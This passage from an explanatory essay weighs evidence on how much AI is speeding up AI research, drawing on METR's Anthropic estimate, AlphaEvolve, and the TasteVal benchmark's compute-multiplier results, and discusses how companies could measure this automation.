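Several other things could produce a gap even if the figure of 12 were right. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Presumably they had skipped the less promising ones, so running 12 times as many experiments wouldn't bring 12 times as many improvements, however cheap the tests were. The baselines also differ, since the employees compared their work with what they would do without AI, while METR compared Anthropic with a period when its staff already had some. The models that METR measured had also finished training by October, so much of the research behind them relied on earlier assistants.

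If a day or two of coding was enough to stop someone trying an idea, as the remark about skipped experiments suggests, then the researcher's time was scarcer than chips for those experiments. They were presumably small, since two days of coding would be little reason to skip a run that costs $50 million.

### Tasks with a quick score

AI research done by AI has progressed fastest where a program can score the result immediately. Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025 its best model made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast, so the speedup doubled every 2.7 months. The score is a running time, so an agent can make a change, time it and try another. The task also leaves a lot of room for improvement. A rewrite is unlikely to make a developer's main training code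 52 times as fast, because engineers have already worked on it for years.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, runs this kind of trial and error in a loop. A person supplies a starting program and another program that scores it. A language model proposes changes to the code, and the system runs and scores each new version. The system stores the better versions in a database and shows some of them to the language model when requesting the next proposals. To save computing, it can try each version on easy cases first and drop those that fail.

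AlphaEvolve sped up an operation used for training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened their training by about 1%. The overall gain was much smaller because the operation takes up only a small part of training time. Testing the change only required timing the operation and checking that its answers were still right, without training Gemini. An operation that gives the same answers in less time is safe to use in a full-size run, so for this kind of change a cheap test is nearly as good as an expensive one. But most changes to training data or to a network's design alter what the model learns, and timing can't show whether the result is better.

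Agents have done worse on research that requires open-ended judgement. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers for problems other than the coding. These are only two cases, and authors may be harsh judges of work on their own questions.

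Benchmarks could exaggerate how much of the research process AI has taken over. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that most benchmarks cover software engineering rather than coming up with ideas or deciding which to pursue. METR has the same worry about its own figure, because Anthropic's index favours tasks that are easy to check. It also thinks the figure could be too low, because growth on the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

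The writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). On his reading, newer models showed no clear improvement on research tasks drawn from OpenAI's real work. If that is right, fast progress on scored tasks needn't mean fast progress in research. But Naam was writing about OpenAI, two months before METR published anything about Anthropic's unreleased models. Both findings can be true if AI mostly helps people do research and still does whole projects poorly on its own. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speed-up so far has come from assistance rather than autonomous work.

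### Choosing better experiments

An AI system could also save computing power by choosing experiments better than people do. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure this skill separately from coding. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a second model (always Claude Opus 4.8) writes the code and runs it on one H100 chip, and the first model reads the results and decides what to do next. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The eight tasks cover subjects such as fine-tuning and choosing pretraining data, and they are kept secret so that models can't learn the answers in advance.

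Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, to work under the same conditions, and used the best attempt at each task as the standard. They then calculated

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needed to reach it

The score used is the final score of whichever did worse, the expert or the model. If the expert's best result took the full 40 hours and a model matches it after 20 hours, the model's multiplier is 2.

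| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

The experts needed less than three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40, while Opus 5.5 needed about 17 hours to match what the experts achieved in 40. The intervals are wide because results differ enormously between tasks and there are only eight tasks. The multiplier of 2.30 is also partly indirect, because the researchers compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and then converted the result into a comparison with experts. They trust the trend more than any single figure. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every 3 months since then.

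Final scores, measured relative to the expert's, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Models have improved quickly at reaching a good result with little computing, but much more slowly at ending with an excellent one. None of the 540 submissions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

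TasteVal also gives evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of going idle. It began to write down what it expected each experiment to show and when it would stop one early. It got about 1.4 times as much out of its chip time, at a 53% higher total cost, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no gain. In a separate test, models tried to predict an experiment's score before anyone ran it. They have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction possible given the randomness in the scores. On the current trend, they won't have closed 90% of it until about 2030, so prediction won't make most experiments unnecessary soon.

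The multiplier would probably be smaller in frontier research. A whole attempt uses roughly a five-millionth of the computing that Epoch estimates went into GPT-4.5's final training run, so none of the experiments can show whether a change that helps on one chip still helps at full scale. The tasks also come with a score that takes minutes to compute and has little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had a score to work with. But frontier researchers usually have to build their own measures of progress, as the model did when the scoring was hidden.

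The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. This weakness is harder to notice when scores have little noise, and it would do more harm when scores are noisy.

An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. Forty hours of chip time at $2.50 an hour costs only $100, so nearly all of the expert's cost was labour, which AI replaced. In a full-size training run, nearly all of the cost is chip time. Even an agent that costs nothing saves very little there, but one that needs half as many runs saves hundreds of millions of dollars.

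### More tests, cheaper tests or better ones

A doubling in the pace of research could come about in different ways:

improvements found = (compute used for tests ÷ compute per test) × share of tests that find an improvement

A company can double the result by using twice as much compute for tests, halving the compute each test needs, or choosing tests that succeed twice as often. The public evidence from Anthropic is consistent with any of these or a combination.

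METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but the published conclusions don't rule it out for experiments. AI assistants may have increased the compute used for experiments even with a fixed number of chips, because researchers who can set up an experiment in an afternoon leave fewer chips idle. AlphaEvolve shows that AI can reduce the compute some runs need, and TasteVal shows that it can choose small experiments well, but neither shows how much of this happened inside Anthropic. If most of the gain came from using idle chips, it will stop growing once all the chips are busy, whereas a gain from choosing better experiments could continue.

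Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how they divide their computing power and how their researchers spend their time, which they consider fairly easy. They also propose randomised comparisons of people and AI, which take much more effort. A company would also have to log the chip-hours each experiment used and whether the team kept the change, to tell well-chosen experiments from those that just used little computing power. METR saw some related data at Anthropic, including training compute by area and records of which employees' work had led to progress. In the public version, Anthropic reduced the detailed description of those data to a summary.
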